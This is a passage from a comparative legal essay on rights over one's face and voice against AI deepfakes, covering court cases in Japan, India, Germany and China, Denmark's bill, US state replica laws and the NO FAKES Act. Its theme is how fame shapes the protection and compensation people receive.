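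On 30 September 2026 a Tokyo court applied this right to an AI-generated voice for the first time. An anonymous TikTok account had used an imitation of the anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal. *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that the account had over 200,000 subscribers and that viewers often remarked on the resemblance. The judge found that the account obviously intended to exploit the commercial appeal of Tsuda's voice. She refused to order the videos' deletion only because the account had already closed. Viewers' comments about the resemblance are useful evidence, but a clone of an unknown person's voice would not attract them.

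This threshold does less damage in Japan than it would in Britain. In the Pink Lady judgment, the court derived the publicity right from a broader personality right, according to the English text published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. That broader right lets anyone object to uses of their portrait that go beyond what a person should have to tolerate in ordinary social life. The teacher could therefore still sue over a misused photograph. It is less clear whether she could sue over her voice, though the Tsuda judgment compared a voice with a portrait as a symbol of individual personality.

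### India's fast orders for film stars

India has no statute on publicity rights, but its High Courts have given celebrities some of the broadest protection anywhere. In September 2023 the Delhi High Court granted the film actor Anil Kapoor an interim order protecting his name, image, voice and a catchphrase. The order covered AI imitations and bound unknown infringers as well as the named defendants. In 2024 the Bombay High Court gave the singer Arijit Singh similar protection against companies offering AI versions of his voice. The actors Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan obtained orders in Delhi in 2025.

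The courts have assembled this protection from passing off, performers' rights and the constitutional right to privacy. Everyone has a right to privacy, but the commercial part of the reasoning does not apply to everyone. In an influential 2012 judgment about an advertisement using the actor Amitabh Bachchan, the Delhi court described a celebrity as someone whom many people know or talk about. That definition can include people outside entertainment. The spiritual leader Sadhguru and the online business educator Ankur Warikoo both obtained orders in 2025, but each already had a large following.

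The nearest equivalent for a private individual is a 2021 Delhi High Court order for a woman identified only as X. Someone had taken ordinary photographs from her social media accounts and put them on a pornographic website. The court ordered the pictures removed, told search engines to stop listing them, and set out how later courts should handle such cases, including a 24-hour limit for removal. The photographs were real, but the reasoning would also cover synthetic ones. X therefore obtained a removal remedy close to the one the film stars get.

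She had to obtain it through privacy and internet law, however, and only after the pictures had appeared on a pornographic site. Kapoor's order also covered merchandise and future imitations. Headlines are a poor guide to how often private individuals win, because newspapers report every film star's order and courts often conceal the names of women in cases like X's. But nothing suggests that an unknown person can easily obtain a general order against future AI imitations of her face.

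### Do other laws protect everyone else?

A fame threshold has a reasonable defence if the law's purpose is to compensate people for lost fees. An actress who is paid to advertise one brand of watch may lose that contract if a fake shows her wearing another. A private individual in the same fake loses no fees. Her injury is to her dignity, which on this view privacy, defamation and intimate image laws should address, so that everyone is protected under one kind of law or the other.

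Another argument for the threshold is that marketable rights can harm their holders. Preminger and Kugler mention an alleged proposal by film studios to scan background actors for one day's pay and use their likenesses forever. In *Lovo*, Oetken raised a similar concern and described a case in which Jacques Cousteau's granddaughter lost a dispute over using the explorer's name and likeness because he had transferred the rights to a society. Someone with little money might sell a property right in her face for very little, so a right that she cannot sell may serve her better. This is a good argument against making everyone's likeness freely transferable, but it does not justify denying unknown people a claim when somebody uses their likeness without asking.

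The division of work also fails in practice, because the other laws leave gaps. Oetken notes that New York has no general judge-made right of privacy, so sections 50 and 51 provide its main privacy claim, and they cover only advertising and trade. Where a state does recognise a wider right, one branch covers the disclosure of private facts, which a fake does not disclose. Another covers publicity that places someone in a false light, but not every state accepts it, and it normally requires wide circulation. Defamation works better for a case like the fake recording of the Maryland principal, which damaged his reputation, than for a fake that everyone knows is fake. If a man clones a female colleague's voice and plays it singing obscene songs at an office party, she may have no good claim in much of the United States.

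Where intimate image laws exist, they cover the largest group of private victims in counts of synthetic media, and none requires the victim to be famous. The people left without protection are mostly those in non-sexual fakes that nobody sells, along with unknown people in British advertisements and dead people who were not famous. Famous people also lose some of these cases. A non-commercial parody of a film star may be as lawful as one of her neighbour. But the star has an extra claim whenever someone tries to make money from the fake, and in some American courts she can also recover damages for the injury to her dignity.

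Arnwine (2025) says she focuses on celebrities in *When Deepfakes Make Celebrities a Dime a Dozen* partly because the available case law involves them. This imbalance probably sustains itself, because judges develop rules from the cases that reach them, and people with lost fees to recover bring more of those cases. Section 51 has been open to everyone for more than a century, but two working actors, with professional witnesses and a commercial defendant, brought the case that established it could cover an AI clone of a living person's voice.

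## Likeness rights that belong to everyone

Anyone can sue under New York's statute, but it covers only advertising and trade. German and Chinese law go further, because a claimant does not have to prove fame or commercial use. Denmark's government wants a similar rule for realistic fakes.

### Germany's right to one's own image

In 1898 two photographers broke into the house where Otto von Bismarck had died and photographed his body. His children stopped publication, but only because the photographers had entered unlawfully. Section 22 of a German statute from 1907, which still applies, forbids distributing or publicly displaying a person's picture without their consent, even if the photographer did not trespass. For ten years after a death, close relatives must consent instead. The parents of a murdered child could therefore object if someone published an animated version of her photograph,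 which they could not do in most American states.

German courts treat any recognisable depiction of a person, including a montage, as a picture, so section 22 can apply to AI images too. It restricts circulating such pictures but not making them. Voices fall under a broader personality right, which the courts derive from the constitution's guarantees of dignity and free personal development.

The main exception, in section 23, is for pictures from "the sphere of contemporary history". Courts used to let newspapers picture royalty, leading politicians and other figures of contemporary history almost whenever they appeared in public. Princess Caroline of Monaco challenged this, and in 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had failed to protect her from photographs of her daily life that contributed nothing to public debate. German courts now weigh the news value of the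 particular picture and article against the person's privacy. In 2012 the European court accepted this method and allowed a photograph of Caroline on a skiing holiday, because the accompanying article discussed the illness of her father, the reigning prince.

The exception protects fakes less than real photographs. A business magazine put the head of Ron Sommer, then chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, on another man's body to illustrate the company's troubles. Sommer accepted the joke but complained that the magazine had also stretched his face by about 5%, which made him look worse. In 2005 the Federal Constitutional Court held that readers expect a photograph to show how someone really looks, so an unmarked alteration misleads them, and that the picture's satirical purpose does not excuse it. A newspaper that may print a real photograph of a minister therefore has a much weaker case for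 printing a realistic fake without a label.

### China's rule against forged portraits

Chinese law once prohibited using a person's portrait without consent only if the use was for profit. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, dropped that condition. Its Article 1019 also expressly forbids infringing someone's portrait right by forging their image with information technology, and Article 1023 extends the rules on portraits to voices. News reports may still use a portrait without consent where this is unavoidable.

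The Beijing Internet Court applied Article 1023 to a cloned voice in April 2024. The claimant, a voice artist surnamed Yin, had recorded audiobooks for a media company. The company passed recordings to a software developer, which trained a text-to-speech product on them, and Yin later found her voice in other people's videos. The defendants relied on the company's copyright in the recordings. The judges held that owning a recording does not include permission to clone the speaker's voice. They said a synthetic voice is protected if the public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it with the person by its tone, intonation and pronunciation. Yin did not have to be famous, though her work meant that some listeners might know her voice.

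She asked for 600,000 yuan and received 250,000 yuan (about $35,000 at the time) from the media company and the developer. The operator of the app through which the voice reached the public owed no damages because it was not at fault.

A face-swap case from the same court shows a limit of rights based on recognition. An app had turned Liao's short videos of herself in period costume into templates in which users could replace her face with their own. She lost on her portrait right because the finished videos no longer showed her face, and her costume and make-up were not enough to make her recognisable. She won under the rules on personal information because the company had processed images of her face without consent. A person whose body appears beneath somebody else's face may also need a claim that does not depend on being recognised.

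### Denmark's bill

Denmark's proposed deepfake law was not in force in early December 2026, though lawyers were already writing about it as a law. *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026), for example, discusses its effects beyond Denmark. Official documents show that its start date has repeatedly slipped. The consultation draft that Folketinget, the Danish parliament, published in 2025 gave a date of 31 March 2026. In June 2026 the European Commission IP Helpdesk (2026) still described a draft, by then due to take effect on 1 July. The government introduced its bill on 8 October, and Politiken's *Kulturminister vil forbyde deling af deepfakes* (2026) reported that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the new year. None of these documents records its adoption.

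The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, the version Denmark notified to the European Commission, contains the fullest official explanation. The October bill keeps the draft's basic design of one protection for everyone and another for performers, though details may have changed.

The general protection forbids publishing a realistic digital imitation of someone's physical characteristics, including their face, voice and movements, without their consent. The claimant does not have to show that the publisher meant harm or made money, and the publisher has to prove consent. The draft also gives performers a separate right over imitations of their performances.

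| | Everyone | Performers and other artists |
|---|---|---|
| What the right covers | Appearance, voice, movements | A performance, such as a song, reading or magic act |
| Nationality | Any | Nationals or residents of the European Economic Area |
| Money | Ordinary civil claim for losses and compensation | Fair payment for the use, damages and possible compensation for non-material harm |
| Court-ordered removal | Yes | Yes |
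| Platform's duty | To act on notices of illegal content | The same, plus copyright rules for sharing services |
| Duration after death | 50 years | 50 years |

The second column covers only some of what happens to a famous person. A fake television interview with a singer imitates no artistic performance, so she must use the general protection. A fake nude of an actress also normally falls under the same provision as a fake nude of a student. But a singer gets a specific right to payment when someone clones her voice to make a new song. The ministry argues that such tracks compete with musicians' own recordings.

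An imitation is "realistic" if people might confuse it with reality. A portrait with neon green skin and pink eyes would probably fall outside the rule, and clearly labeling an image as artificial also makes confusion less likely. Sexual fakes humiliate people even when nobody is fooled, so Denmark's criminal law would have to deal with many of them.

The draft's publication requirement leaves another gap. The Star's *Denmark eyes new law to protect citizens from AI deepfakes* (2025) reports that in 2021 an unknown Instagram account sent Marie Watson, a Danish video game streamer, her own holiday photograph, altered to make her look naked. The draft would give her a claim for removal only if the sender had posted the image publicly, because it does not cover private sharing. It is uncertain whether sharing an image in a group chat of thirty classmates would count as public.

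The draft exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody or criticism of power. It does not exempt misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The ministry's example is a realistic imitation of a police chief urging people to take the law into their own hands. News organisations may also show a fake when they need to in order to report on it, but not merely as decoration. According to Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, a written question to the minister, the think tank Justitia objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", which could leave satirists unsure of what they may publish. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the October bill keeps both the exemption and its limit.

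The person depicted would start enforcement by reporting the fake to the platform. Neither protection carries a criminal penalty. Most of the pressure on platforms to act comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets rules for how they handle illegal content. Kulturministeriet, the culture ministry, said in its summary of the 2025 political agreement that Danish regulators and the European Commission could fine a platform that neglects its duties, for example by ignoring notices. It also said the rules would apply only in Denmark, so people elsewhere might still see a picture that a platform had blocked for Danish users.

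### Dignity or property

Denmark's plan to use copyright law to give people a right over their faces has been criticised by the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, who called it and a similar Dutch plan the right idea in the wrong legal framework. A member of parliament put his criticism to the minister in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025). Copyright normally helps people share works in return for payment, whereas the bill is meant to stop sharing. Visser (2026), in *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes*, traces the Dutch plan to the member of parliament Rosemarijn Dral.

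The objection reflects a choice between two theories. On the dignity theory, a fake wrongs someone by taking away her control over how others see her, whether or not anyone profits. Her right is too closely tied to her person for her to sell it outright. On the property theory, a likeness is an asset that its owner can license and leave to heirs, and its price measures the loss. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) describes the Danish plan as a departure from Europe's tradition of personality rights that people cannot transfer.

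The departure is smaller for ordinary people than this suggests. The draft lets anyone withdraw consent to future publication, though contract law applies if they gave that consent in a contract. Because personal characteristics are so closely tied to personality, the draft also excludes the general protection from collective licensing, in which an organisation grants permission for many rightsholders at once.

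Denmark also didn't need copyright to give people a right of removal. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Digital Services Act covers content that is illegal under either EU or national law, so another Danish statute could have created the right. Copyright makes more difference to performers. The draft extends to them the EU rule that can make a sharing platform liable for users' uploads unless it has tried to get permission and to block material that rightsholders have identified. The general protection includes no equivalent rule, so a private individual may have to report each new copy herself.

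The property label matters more in the United States. In *Dignity and Deepfakes* (2025), Michael Goodyear proposes using the right of publicity to protect dignity. In the 1890s, portable cameras let amateurs photograph people without their knowledge, and newspapers spread the pictures. The lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis responded by arguing for a right to privacy, and Goodyear traces the right of publicity to that argument. In his account, the right of publicity protected feelings and reputation from the start, and courts only later tied it to commercial use.

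Goodyear then relies on an exception in Section 230, which usually blocks the claims that best fit the injury, such as defamation, but allows intellectual property claims. He wants courts to treat the right of publicity as intellectual property and stop requiring a commercial use, so that victims could sue platforms over sexual fakes and other fakes that nobody sells. A platform that learned of an unlawful fake would have to remove it or risk damages. He prefers this to the TAKE IT DOWN Act partly because courts have already built free speech limits into the right of publicity, while the Act's removal duty has no such limits.

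Others want to keep the right economic. Goodyear quotes Sarah Howes, who wrote about the right in 2019: "It is not about hurt feelings and it should be about economics." The practical argument for treating the right as property is that it gives claimants remedies they can use. A singer has a market price on which to base damages, and may also have a record company that has bought or licensed the right and so has a reason to pay for the lawsuit. A student has no buyer for the right to her likeness. The only advantage of property that would help her is the way around Section 230, and Goodyear's proposal is meant to give her that without the other features of property.

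Goodyear's solution might not survive in court, and he accepts that it depends on several contested points. The Ninth Circuit's reading of Section 230 already rules it out in California. The newscaster who won in the Third Circuit had sued under Pennsylvania's statute, which protects only identities with commercial value. If a court dropped that condition to help private individuals, it would weaken the reason for calling the right intellectual property. An express exception to Section 230 for harmful fakes would be more secure, but Congress would have to pass it.

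### What equal rights have paid

German cases show how an equal right can produce unequal awards. In advertising cases, a claimant can ask for the fee the advertiser should have paid, which rises with fame. In 2006 a Hamburg court awarded €200,000 to Joschka Fischer, a former foreign minister, over a newspaper advertisement that showed his face with a baby's features. In August 2025 a Berlin court awarded €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, after a YouTuber used an AI imitation of his voice in two videos. The court set the missing fee at €2,000 per video. Under the same method, someone who had never sold a recording might receive very little.

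Compensation for injured dignity can serve people whose image has no market value better than a licence fee does. In 1958 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld an award of 10,000 marks, nearly two years' average pay, to a brewery owner and amateur rider whose picture was used to advertise a potency drug. The lower court had based the sum on a licence fee, but the federal court treated it as compensation for humiliation because he would never have agreed to the advertisement at any price. However, German courts reserve such awards for serious violations, and the publisher's profits can increase them. Caroline of Monaco received 180,000 marks in 1996, about three and a half years' average pay, after magazines published material that included an invented interview with her. The court wanted the sum to deter publishers. Linking awards to profits favours famous people, because invented interviews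 with unknown people do not sell magazines.

Chinese awards track fame less closely. Yin received 250,000 yuan, more than the roughly 200,000 that the Beijing Internet Court had earlier awarded a public figure after an app let users create an AI companion with his or her name and portrait. But the court based Yin's award partly on the value of similar products and how often people had played hers. The award compensated her for a voice that companies had sold, and a private individual in a fake that circulates for free could not point to such sales.

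The claimants in the leading cases are mostly performers, politicians or people with some following, though disputes settled by letter leave no judgment. The two Danish Supreme Court rulings that the ministry cites on the use of personal images concerned an actor, Buster Larsen, and a television presenter, Andrea Elisabeth Rudolph. Private individuals do win orders that involve no money. One such order, which the German federal court upheld in 2015, did not depend on the claimant's market value. It required a man to delete intimate pictures of his former partner, even though she had consented when he took them.

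Public figures can also lose cases that a private individual would win. The car rental company Sixt ran an advertisement showing members of the German government, with Oskar Lafontaine's face crossed out. He had resigned as finance minister after a few months, and the joke was that Sixt also leased cars to employees on probation. Lower courts awarded Lafontaine €100,000 as a licence fee, but the Federal Court of Justice rejected his claim in 2006 because the advertisement commented on a political event and did not suggest that he endorsed the company. A private employee mocked like this after losing his job would have had a much stronger claim.

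The Danish draft makes the same distinction. Politicians, senior officials and some business leaders must tolerate more criticism than other people, and courts would consider this when deciding whether a fake is lawful satire. Stampe told reporters that someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak, and that it may have carried a satire label. She still considered it a violation. Under her bill, she might have a weaker claim to have the video removed than a private citizen would.

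## Digital replica laws in the United States

Denmark's bill would create a right for everyone and a separate right for performers in the same statute. American states have mostly chosen one or the other, and some have laws that cover only the dead. Byte Back counts digital replica statutes in Tennessee, California, Illinois, New York, Utah, Arkansas, Montana and Washington. Rothman also lists one in Louisiana, so the total depends on how specifically a law must address replicas to be counted.

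### Who the state laws cover

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, protects everyone's voice and likeness, whether or not the person has made money from them. It covers advertising and fundraising, as well as making a person's voice or likeness available to the public while knowing that the use is unauthorised. A teacher could therefore sue over a fake recording that was not used to sell anything, which New York's 1903 statute would not allow. Films may still portray real people, unless the film is meant to make viewers think it is an authentic recording of them, and succeeds.

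The Act also lets record companies enforce the rights of artists under contract to them, but no company has a similar power to enforce the teacher's rights.

California passed two laws in 2024, both written mainly for entertainers. AB 2602 governs contracts that let a digital replica do work the person would otherwise have done. It may help an actor whose employer wants to reuse her face, but it gives nobody a claim against a stranger who makes a replica. AB 1836 extended the state's existing right over dead people's identities to digital replicas in films and other audiovisual works, which had been exempt. That right exists only if the dead person's identity had commercial value, so an actor's heirs can now object if a studio casts a replica of him, but a private individual's heirs cannot.

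New York's law on replicas of the dead depends on occupation rather than fame. It covers people who lived in the state when they died and who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for money. A pianist who worked for years in hotel bars therefore qualifies, but a famous novelist does not. Until an amendment in December 2025, the law applied only to replicas likely to deceive the public. It now prohibits knowingly using a replica of these performers in a film, sound recording or live musical performance, according to Bigman's *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment*. The exceptions include parody, news and biography. New York also generally lets film-makers show dead performers as themselves, while California has no general exception for this, so heirs in California have somewhat more control.

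Digital replica laws in Montana and Washington expressly cover ordinary people. Montana's *HB 513* (2025) gives residents a property right in their name, voice and visual likeness, whether or not they profit from it. Washington's *Substitute Senate Bill 5886* (2026) extends a personality right that everyone already had, wherever they live, to cover a "forged digital likeness". The Washington bill's effective date is 11 June 2026, according to Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026).

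| Law | Who is covered | Which uses | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Everyone | Advertising, fundraising, or knowingly making an unauthorised voice or likeness public | The person or whoever holds the rights; record companies for their artists |
| California, AB 2602 | People whose contracts let a replica do their work | Replacing that work | No new claim against outsiders |
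| California, AB 1836 | Dead people whose identity had commercial value | Adds replicas in films and other audiovisual works | Whoever holds the rights |
| New York, as amended in 2025 | Dead performers who lived in the state | Films, sound recordings, live music | Whoever holds the rights |
| Montana, HB 513 | Residents | Commercial use | The person, or someone who has acquired or exclusively licensed the rights |
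| Washington, SSB 5886 | Everyone | Goods, advertising, fundraising | Whoever owns the right |

Frankfurt Kurnit's *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law* describes the new statute as having unusually broad reach. The statute does cover an unusually broad range of people, but not of uses. A student whose classmate posts a fake nude of her without making money from it has no claim under the statute, and probably none in Montana. Montana's law also requires proof that the publisher actually knew that the depiction was a fake of her and that she had not agreed to it.

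New Hampshire has made it a felony to create or distribute a deepfake in order to cause someone financial or reputational harm. That law would fit the fake recording of the Maryland principal better than Montana's or Washington's.

### A federal right for everyone

The NO FAKES Act, which is not yet law, would create a national right over digital replicas. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The committee also replaced the text that the bill's sponsors had introduced in May.

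The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A replica must be computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as that person. Anyone who knowingly makes one available to the public without permission could be liable, even if they sell nothing, and labelling it as AI-generated would be no defence. The bill would cover a fake nude on a public website and the recording of the Maryland principal, but not a picture that a boy shows to three friends on his phone.

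A living person would not have to prove fame or lost income to have this right. The bill would also give private individuals the way around Section 230 that Goodyear wanted courts to create, because its text classifies it as a law pertaining to intellectual property. A student could then sue a platform over a fake nude, although the platform would usually avoid liability if it removed the picture after a valid notice.

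Rothman nevertheless sees signs that the drafters had the entertainment industries in mind, including the bill's full title, the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act.

The bill would leave a good deal of state law in place. It would override state claims about replicas in "expressive works", such as films and songs, but not state laws about digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025, or statutes specifically about sexual or election-related replicas, whatever their date. The ELVIS Act would therefore probably survive, as Byte Back notes. New York's amendment of December 2025 looks more vulnerable, because it came after the cut-off and applies directly to films and recordings. Montana's and Washington's laws also came too late, but many of the advertisements they cover may not count as expressive works. In *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act*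 (2026), Fenwick expects the bill to override most existing state laws, which seems too strong given these exceptions.

The cut-off could still treat victims in different states unequally. In many states, a private individual's best claim rests on a judge-made privacy rule that long predates any talk of digital replicas. Rothman (2025) notes that such a rule may or may not count as a law "regarding a digital replica". If it doesn't, a woman in one of these states could lose her state claim over a fake of her in a film, while a woman in Tennessee would keep hers. Both would have the new federal claim.

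### Record companies and recording artists

If someone clones a singer's voice or face, the bill would let both the singer and her record company sue. The company must have either a contract for her exclusive services as a recording artist or an exclusive licence to distribute at least one work containing her performance. Under that wording, a label she left years ago could sue over a new clone if it still held an exclusive licence to distribute one of her old albums. The bill does not require the singer to agree to the lawsuit.

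The provision does not require a recording artist to be famous. A recording artist is anyone who makes or performs in sound recordings for money, so a bar singer signed to a small label would qualify. But the provision does give professional musicians a second claimant, often one with its own lawyers and a financial reason to sue. A parent or guardian could sue for a child, but no school, employer or charity could sue for an adult victim who cannot afford to. A charity could send a removal notice with the victim's permission, but it could do no more without acquiring the victim's rights.

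The investment argument for this provision is reasonable, because a label that has paid to record and promote a singer loses money when listeners stream a clone instead. Law firms already see the right as something to trade, and Paul Hastings' *The Next Music Asset* discusses its long-term significance for music companies beyond enforcement. But a label's interests can differ from its singer's. The label might sue fans whose imitations she enjoys or with whom she would rather settle quietly.

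### Seventy years for an actor, ten for a nurse

Everyone's right would pass to their heirs and last for ten years after death. The heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to a maximum of 70 years after death, if they showed authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness in commerce during the previous two years.

Suppose an actor and a nurse both die in 2030. The nurse's family would normally lose the right in 2040, while the actor's heirs could keep it until 2100 and might not have to license a replica of him to do so. The committee added a rule that a film or recording counts as public use if it is still on sale and the person is readily identifiable in it. If a star's films remain on streaming services, the heirs would therefore mostly just need to file the renewal form with the Copyright Office on time.

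Rothman saw no justification for the 2025 bill to protect people whose likenesses are used commercially after death for so much longer than everyone else. She also warned that the bill could push families into selling a dead relative's likeness to keep control of it. The committee's rule about films eases that pressure on the actor's family but does little for the nurse's family, which would have to start using her likeness commercially to stop others from doing so.

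Letting unused rights expire allows historians and artists to work without tracing distant heirs, but commercial use is a poor test of whether a family still cares. The parents of a murdered child would ordinarily lose control of her likeness after ten years. But if a true-crime documentary showing her photograph were still on sale, the literal wording would let them renew their rights, even if they hated the documentary.

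The gap between famous and ordinary people would be widest for those who are already dead. Heirs of someone who died at least ten years before the Act passed could claim the right only if they showed public use of the person's voice or likeness in the two years before it passed. They would have only 90 days from the Act's starting date to register, a deadline that the estates of film stars employ people to track.

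### Faces that match by coincidence

The committee added the bill's only provision that mentions public recognition, which concerns accidental lookalikes. PYMNTS describes it as narrowing liability for coincidental resemblances to people who are not famous. A publisher would have a defence if the resemblance was purely coincidental and the person had either no public recognition or no commercial value in their voice or likeness.

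Because of the word "or", a claimant would need both recognition and commercial value to be safe from this defence. A film star has both, but a town councillor may have only recognition and a voice actor only commercial value, so either could face the same defence as a private individual.

How much this would matter depends on what the rest of the bill already requires. A shampoo company might generate a woman's face for an advertisement on its own website and, by chance, produce an exact likeness of Ana, a dental nurse. It would not be liable while it didn't know that Ana existed, because the bill makes a company like this liable only if it knows, or wilfully avoids knowing, that it is using an unauthorised replica. If Ana then wrote to the company and sent photographs of herself, it would still escape liability if it took the advertisement down as soon as it feasibly could. The same would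 be true if the face had accidentally matched a film star's.

The difference appears only if the company refuses. The film star could then sue and win despite the coincidence. Ana could not.

The defence could also affect removal. Platforms would have to act on Ana's notice, but the person who posted the picture could reply that the resemblance was coincidental and ask the platform to restore it, a reply a film star would not face. The poster would have to sign the reply before a notary and risk a penalty for lying, but Ana might still have to sue to keep the picture down.

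The clause should make little difference to most of the people included in counts of synthetic media. Someone who feeds a classmate's photograph into a nudification tool cannot honestly call the result a coincidence. The greater danger is that a defendant will claim coincidence anyway. Ana cannot see the prompts and source pictures that would show whether the company started with her face, and the bill does not clearly assign the burden of proof. It is also unclear whether a resemblance is "purely coincidental" when the image generator was trained on millions of photographs that included hers.

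Some rule like this is probably necessary. If a generated face looked enough like one person in a million to fool that person's friends, about 340 people in a country of 340 million could object to each invented character. Letting any of them block publication would make it risky to publish any realistic synthetic face. There are fewer film stars, and an audience that sees a star's face will usually think of the star.

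That argument is weaker for sexual images. The bill removes its exceptions for satire and news when a replica is sexually explicit, but it keeps the coincidence defence. If a pornographic video happened to show Ana's face and its publisher refused to take it down, her colleagues would recognise her as readily as the public would recognise an actress, but only the actress could be sure that the publisher couldn't use the defence against her.

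### What public figures have to tolerate

The bill's exceptions for news, satire and biography mostly limit claims by public figures. The bill would allow a replica in a genuine news or sports report if the replica is relevant to the subject. It would allow documentaries and biographical dramas, including somewhat fictionalised ones, unless they give the false impression of being authentic recordings. Replicas in genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody would be allowed if the use is consistent with the public interest. The bill would also exempt fleeting uses and relevant advertisements for permitted works.

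Filmmakers rarely make biographical dramas about private individuals unless something terrible has happened to them, and a private individual suing over a fake would seldom have to answer the argument that it was satire. Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the bill's sponsors, could face that argument. Someone has already used her likeness in a deceptive fake, and if the maker of another called it satire, her claim might depend on whether a judge agreed.

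Free speech groups think the exceptions are too weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued before the committee's vote that the bill would apply to parody, news and criticism. Bigman finds the bill's exceptions narrower than New York's, because satire must be "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest, and judges will have to decide what those words mean. EFF also said the bill would create a property right in a person's "general style". But the bill's definition doesn't support that claim, because a replica must be readily identifiable as someone's voice or visual likeness.

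None of these exceptions would apply to a replica showing sexually explicit conduct, so the maker of a pornographic fake of an actress could not defend it as parody. But the bill takes its definition of sexually explicit conduct from federal criminal law, which limits it to sexual acts and lascivious display of the genitals or nearby areas. Many of the pictures that people asked Grok to make, such as women in more revealing clothes, would probably fall outside that definition, so the person who posted one could still try to defend it as satire.

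Public figures also face a harder test in defamation cases, where they must prove that the defendant made a false statement knowingly or recklessly. The Supreme Court introduced this "actual malice" test for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to other public figures, including people who are prominent only in a particular controversy. In 1988 it applied the same test when the preacher Jerry Falwell sued *Hustler* magazine for emotional distress over a parody advertisement.

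Private individuals have an easier standard to meet in defamation suits than public officials and public figures do. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) let states choose the standard, as long as they required some degree of fault, and most chose negligence. If a newspaper carelessly published a fake recording of a mayor and a shopkeeper plotting a fraud, the shopkeeper could win damages while the mayor lost.

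Having to prove actual malice puts public figures at a real disadvantage in defamation cases, but deepfakes reduce that disadvantage. Someone who makes a realistic fake knows that the event never happened, so actual malice should not be hard to prove if he presents the fake as real. The test mainly protects people who share the fake believing it is genuine. Neither public figures nor private individuals have much of a claim over an obvious fake.

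Under the bill, the shopkeeper would have to prove actual knowledge or wilful avoidance of it against anyone other than a platform, just as the mayor would. The bill does not copy the easier standard for private individuals, so proving that the newspaper was careless would not be enough.

### Signing away a replica

Rothman's main objection is that people can lose a right if they can license it. She uses the term "deceptively-authorized" for a deepfake that somebody has legal permission to make, although the person depicted never knowingly approved it. The permission might come from an old employment contract, a manager or a website's terms of service. Such a deepfake can humiliate the person depicted as much as an unauthorised one, but that person can't easily sue because, on paper, they agreed to it.

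Companies reused performances without fresh consent before AI. In the 1990s, a federal court let a video game company reuse martial artists' performances from one version of a game in another without asking them again. Mundy (2026) raises the same problem for college athletes in *Limits of AI-Generated Performance Licensing*. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs most American college sport, has claimed perpetual ownership of players' likeness rights. Mundy asks whether courts should enforce such sweeping agreements if the holder wants to make deepfakes of the players or sells the rights to someone who does.

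*Copyrighting People* (Rothman, 2024) objects to the copyright model behind many replica laws. Copyright gives authors rights to encourage them to produce more works, but a person's likeness exists without that incentive. The model can also give someone else rights in a person's replica. Metaphysic, a company that makes authorised replicas of performers, has applied to register its founder's replica for copyright. If replicas qualify, whoever owns the copyright in one may be able to control how others use it, including the person it depicts.

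State laws do little to prevent such losses. Tennessee, Montana and Washington all let a living person transfer the right completely. The NO FAKES Act would ban complete transfers during a person's lifetime, including through bankruptcy. EFF, which opposed an earlier version, conceded that this would prevent companies from tricking or pressuring people into giving up total control.

The bill would still allow licences. A living adult's licence could last no more than ten years, and it would have to be in writing and include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. A minor's licence could last no more than five years, would end at 18 and would need a court's approval, so a sixteen-year-old could not validly license her replica just by ticking a box in a photo app.

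Rothman's detailed criticism of these limits concerned the 2025 version of the bill, which let an "authorized representative" sign for a living adult. An athlete's manager could have approved replicas without telling him. The committee's revision addresses this objection, one of her strongest, by requiring the adult to sign personally. In *Roadmap to the Right of Publicity*, Rothman calls the revised bill "mostly improved".

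American law generally accepts electronic signatures, so a nineteen-year-old might license her digital replica by clicking "I agree" on terms she has not read. Whether the licence was valid could depend on how courts read the words "reasonably specific". Rothman asks whether "in audio-visual works" or promotions for a brand of soda would be specific enough, and thinks the limit would be useless if courts accepted both. She wants people to have a lawyer before they license a replica. The committee did not add that requirement, which would protect ordinary people but would also make small, harmless licences expensive.

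The ten-year limit also would not stop a company from using replicas it had already made under the licence, in ways the licence allowed, after the licence ended. A company that produced an advertisement in the last month of the tenth year might run it for another twenty years.

The limits do not apply if a collective agreement that addresses digital replicas governs the licence. A member of SAG-AFTRA, the main American actors' union, could therefore grant a longer or vaguer licence than the bill allows others to grant, and a child actor's licence would not need the court approval otherwise required. This gives studios more freedom, but Rothman thinks union members could end up better protected, since a union can bargain for stricter terms than the bill's. Most union members are not stars, but non-union models, college athletes and users of photo apps have no one to bargain for them, and neither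 do union actors whose contracts predate their membership.

The bill would also exempt conduct covered by a licence or contract signed before the Act became law. A college athlete who has already signed away the use of his likeness, for example, would have no claim under the Act against a company that stayed within the terms of his contract.

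## Laws against sexual images made or shared without consent

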